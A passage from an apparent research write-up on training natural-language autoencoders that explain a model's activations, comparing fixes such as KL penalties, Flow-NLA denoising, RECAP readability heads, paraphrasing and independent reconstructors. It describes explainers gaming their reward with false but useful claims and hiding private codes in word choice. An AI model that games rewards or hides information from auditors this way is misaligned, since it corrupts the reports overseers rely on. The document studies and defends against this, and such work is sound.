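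Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, which also considerably lowered the final quality. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality, when they used the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models or penalized variance among the scores. A KL penalty therefore seems to work best alongside a better scorer. It makes unusual text less likely, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors and does little to prevent false claims in familiar wording.

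Early stopping has a similar limitation. Rentschler and Roberts could avoid the collapse by stopping when accuracy on known answers peaked, but the evaluator remained just as easy to fool. Researchers training explainers have no comparable measure of overall accuracy, though partial measures may help. In the runs by Lek and colleagues, the explanations stopped getting better at distinguishing similar texts after about 200 updates, while training continued to 1,600. Stopping at 200 would have sacrificed little on that measure, but the explanations might still have been gaining other useful information.

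A length limit prevents a few specific exploits. The limit in Anthropic's NLAs rules out copying the whole passage, and a tighter one would leave less room for several contradictory guesses at a name. The claims that fit within a limit can still be false. A maximum length also doesn't help if a judge rewards leaving things out, as in the summaries without numbers.

Dropping the logarithm from Anthropic's reward weakens the incentive to make small gains in reconstruction. The writing improved at the same FVE, so the improvement wasn't simply due to less training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported no effect on false claims, and there is little reason to expect one, since the reward still depends only on how close the reconstruction is.

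### Denoising the activation

Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to do. In an ordinary NLA, true information earns nothing if it leaves the mean of the possible activations unchanged. Their method, Flow-NLA, is meant to reward such information. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. One training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of an activation, as before.
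2. The method rescales the activation to a vector x and mixes it with random noise ε: x_t = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1. The mixture is almost clean when b is near 0 and almost pure noise when b is near 1.
3. The reconstructor receives the noisy vector, the noise level and one explanation. It predicts v = a·ε − b·x, called the velocity. Its estimate of the noise is then ε̂ = b·x_t + a·v̂, where v̂ is the predicted velocity.
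4. The method measures the error in the estimated noise at many noise levels and combines the errors into a reward for that explanation.
5. GRPO updates the verbalizer, with the usual KL penalty, and the reconstructor trains on the new explanations.

The reward is

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² ds, for s from −8 to 8

where s = ln(a²/b²) measures how much signal remains relative to the noise, and E is the average over random noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation of an activation, R is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of that activation given the explanation, according to the reconstructor. GRPO compares explanations of the same activation, so the extra term doesn't matter.

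The earlier example with four possible activations shows why the noise helps. The actual activation points right, at (1, 0). Suppose that noise moves it to (0.55, 0.5), after rescaling, and that the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6. The reconstructor can then calculate how likely each direction is.

| Explanation | Right | Up | Left | Down | Best estimate | Squared error |
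|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | 2% | 3% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

The noisy vector nearly rules out left and down, and "horizontal" rules out up. Together they identify the activation, so the explanation now earns a reward. Averaged over all noise levels, "horizontal" raises R by about ln 2, or 0.69, because it halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

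This reward can also favor admitting uncertainty. Suppose the verbalizer knows only that the activation is horizontal. If it writes "horizontal", the reconstructor gives the correct direction a probability of ½, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. If it guesses "right" and the reconstructor gives that direction 99%, the log-likelihood averages about −2.3 over correct and wrong guesses. But the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer, so if the verbalizer keeps guessing at random, "right" comes to mean "right or left", and the guess earns the same reward as "horizontal". Flow-NLA removes the blind spot about means, but a false word can still acquire a useful meaning.

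### How well Flow-NLA worked

Two earlier versions of the reward had problems. One measured the error at a single random noise level. When there was almost no noise, the activation was visible anyway, so a matching explanation scored only 0.003 better than a mismatched one. The other generated 16 possible activations from each explanation and compared them with the real one. During training, these samples became too similar, even as the average reconstruction improved.

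Lek and colleagues compared the final version with their ordinary NLAs for the same three models, using the tests described earlier.

| Target model and method | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per explanation | Questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
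| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B, ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The false claims decreased without a clear loss of useful information, though predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the rise in unsupported claims that ordinary training causes. Their share stayed near or below its level after the warm start.

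This is the best result so far for a changed reward on NLAs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denoising. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, which changes more slowly than the current reconstructor used in ordinary training. That could make it harder for the verbalizer to exploit a reconstructor's temporary quirks. The explanations for Qwen and Gemma were also slightly worse at separating similar texts, so a small part of the improvement may come from less specific claims.

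Even with Flow-NLA, between 61% and 73% of the claims the judge assessed had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The judge didn't assess claims about the target model's hidden computation, which an auditor most wants to rely on. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that explanations accurately describe the source text or how the model works.

### Training the target model to stay readable

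No reward can make a verbalizer report a detail that the activation doesn't contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore changes the target model itself, with a method called RECAP. During the model's training, small linear classifiers called heads try to read chosen facts from its activations. The model is then trained to minimize

L = L_language + w · L_heads

where L_language is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is low when the heads answer correctly, and w sets how much that matters. The facts come directly from the text, so the heads have correct answers to learn from and no explanation is involved.

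Dingeto also tried the more obvious approach of training the target model to make its activations easier to reconstruct, but this removed information from them. The activations moved closer to what the reconstruction could already express, and even new probes could not recover the lost details. The model predicted text as well as before, so the problem did not show up in its ordinary loss.

Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M by continuing its training with heads for 64 common content words. The heads were trained to predict which of these words had occurred in the last 64 tokens and, where possible, which one was eight tokens back. Probes trained separately from the heads then ranked a text that contained a given word above one that didn't 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for an ordinary model.

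With 64 words, the language-modeling loss rose by 0.010 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. This was within the margin of error. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, and the probability fell by 13% to 18%. Because most of the 512 words were rare, the heads could also get a low loss on their own task by always answering "absent", until Dingeto gave more weight to the words that were present.

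A verbalizer trained on the RECAP model stated these words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% on the ordinary model. The probe was right about 80% of the time when it reported as many of the words as the verbalizer did, and neither larger reconstructors nor a direct reward for true words brought the verbalizer up to that level. At least a third of the words the verbalizer stated were still false but affected the reconstruction. For the artificial stories, where the same method raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, the verbalizers were almost always right about the chosen facts and no private codes appeared.

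The probe is therefore the more reliable product of RECAP. An auditor can use it to check what the verbalizer writes, even when someone has edited the explanation to deceive the reconstructor. Dingeto replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that gave the best reconstruction. These replacements avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause, but the probe still ranked the true words above the false ones 95% of the time. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

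This applies only to facts that someone chose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. An auditor looking for an unknown motive can't choose it in advance. The heads also have to stay in training. Most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps of removing them, although using them in every tenth step preserved much of it. A readable fact may also play no role in the model's behavior, since replacing the activations that held these facts barely changed what the model did.

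### Paraphrasing explanations before scoring them

The rewriting tests on Anthropic's NLAs measured how much a paraphrase lowers the reconstruction score. An untested proposal is to make this part of training. Another language model, ideally from a different family, would paraphrase each explanation, and the reconstructor would receive only the paraphrase:

reward = −‖h − R(P(z))‖²

Here z is the explanation, P is the paraphraser and R is the reconstructor. If the verbalizer hid information in its choice between "but" and "however", the paraphraser would often change the word, so the hidden information would earn little reward. Using several different paraphrasers would make such a code even harder to maintain.

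The method would probably help current NLAs only modestly, because their explanations already keep most of their reconstruction score when paraphrased. It would mainly guard against codes that might develop with more training. It would require generating another text for every explanation, and paraphrasing would no longer be a held-out test. It would not remove codes made of claims or ordinary false claims.

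### Scoring with an unrelated reconstructor

Codes like the one with Anna depend on a reconstructor that has learned them. In the artificial stories, an audit after training exposed the codes by switching to an independent reconstructor. Using an independent reconstructor during training, as part of the reward, is untested.

In the sales example, when the item is red, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer gives "the buyer was Anna" the full reward of 0, but an independent reconstructor gives it only −0.59. Both would give "the item was red" a reward of 0, so training on the lower of the two rewards would favor "the item was red".

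The independent reconstructor must not learn from this verbalizer's explanations. Several reconstructors with different random seeds would all learn the code if they trained on the same text. But a reconstructor that never updates may fail to reward legitimate improvements. In the Flow-NLA runs, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on new explanations over the first 200 updates, but by only 5.7 on explanations from the start of training, so much of what it learned was specific to the verbalizer's current output. A frozen reconstructor still scored the new explanations higher than the old ones (0.466 compared with 0.332), so at least part of the improvement didn't depend on joint training. This suggests that an independent scorer could provide a usable reward.

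It would not remove errors that are informative to any reader, such as the name of the wrong Joseon king.
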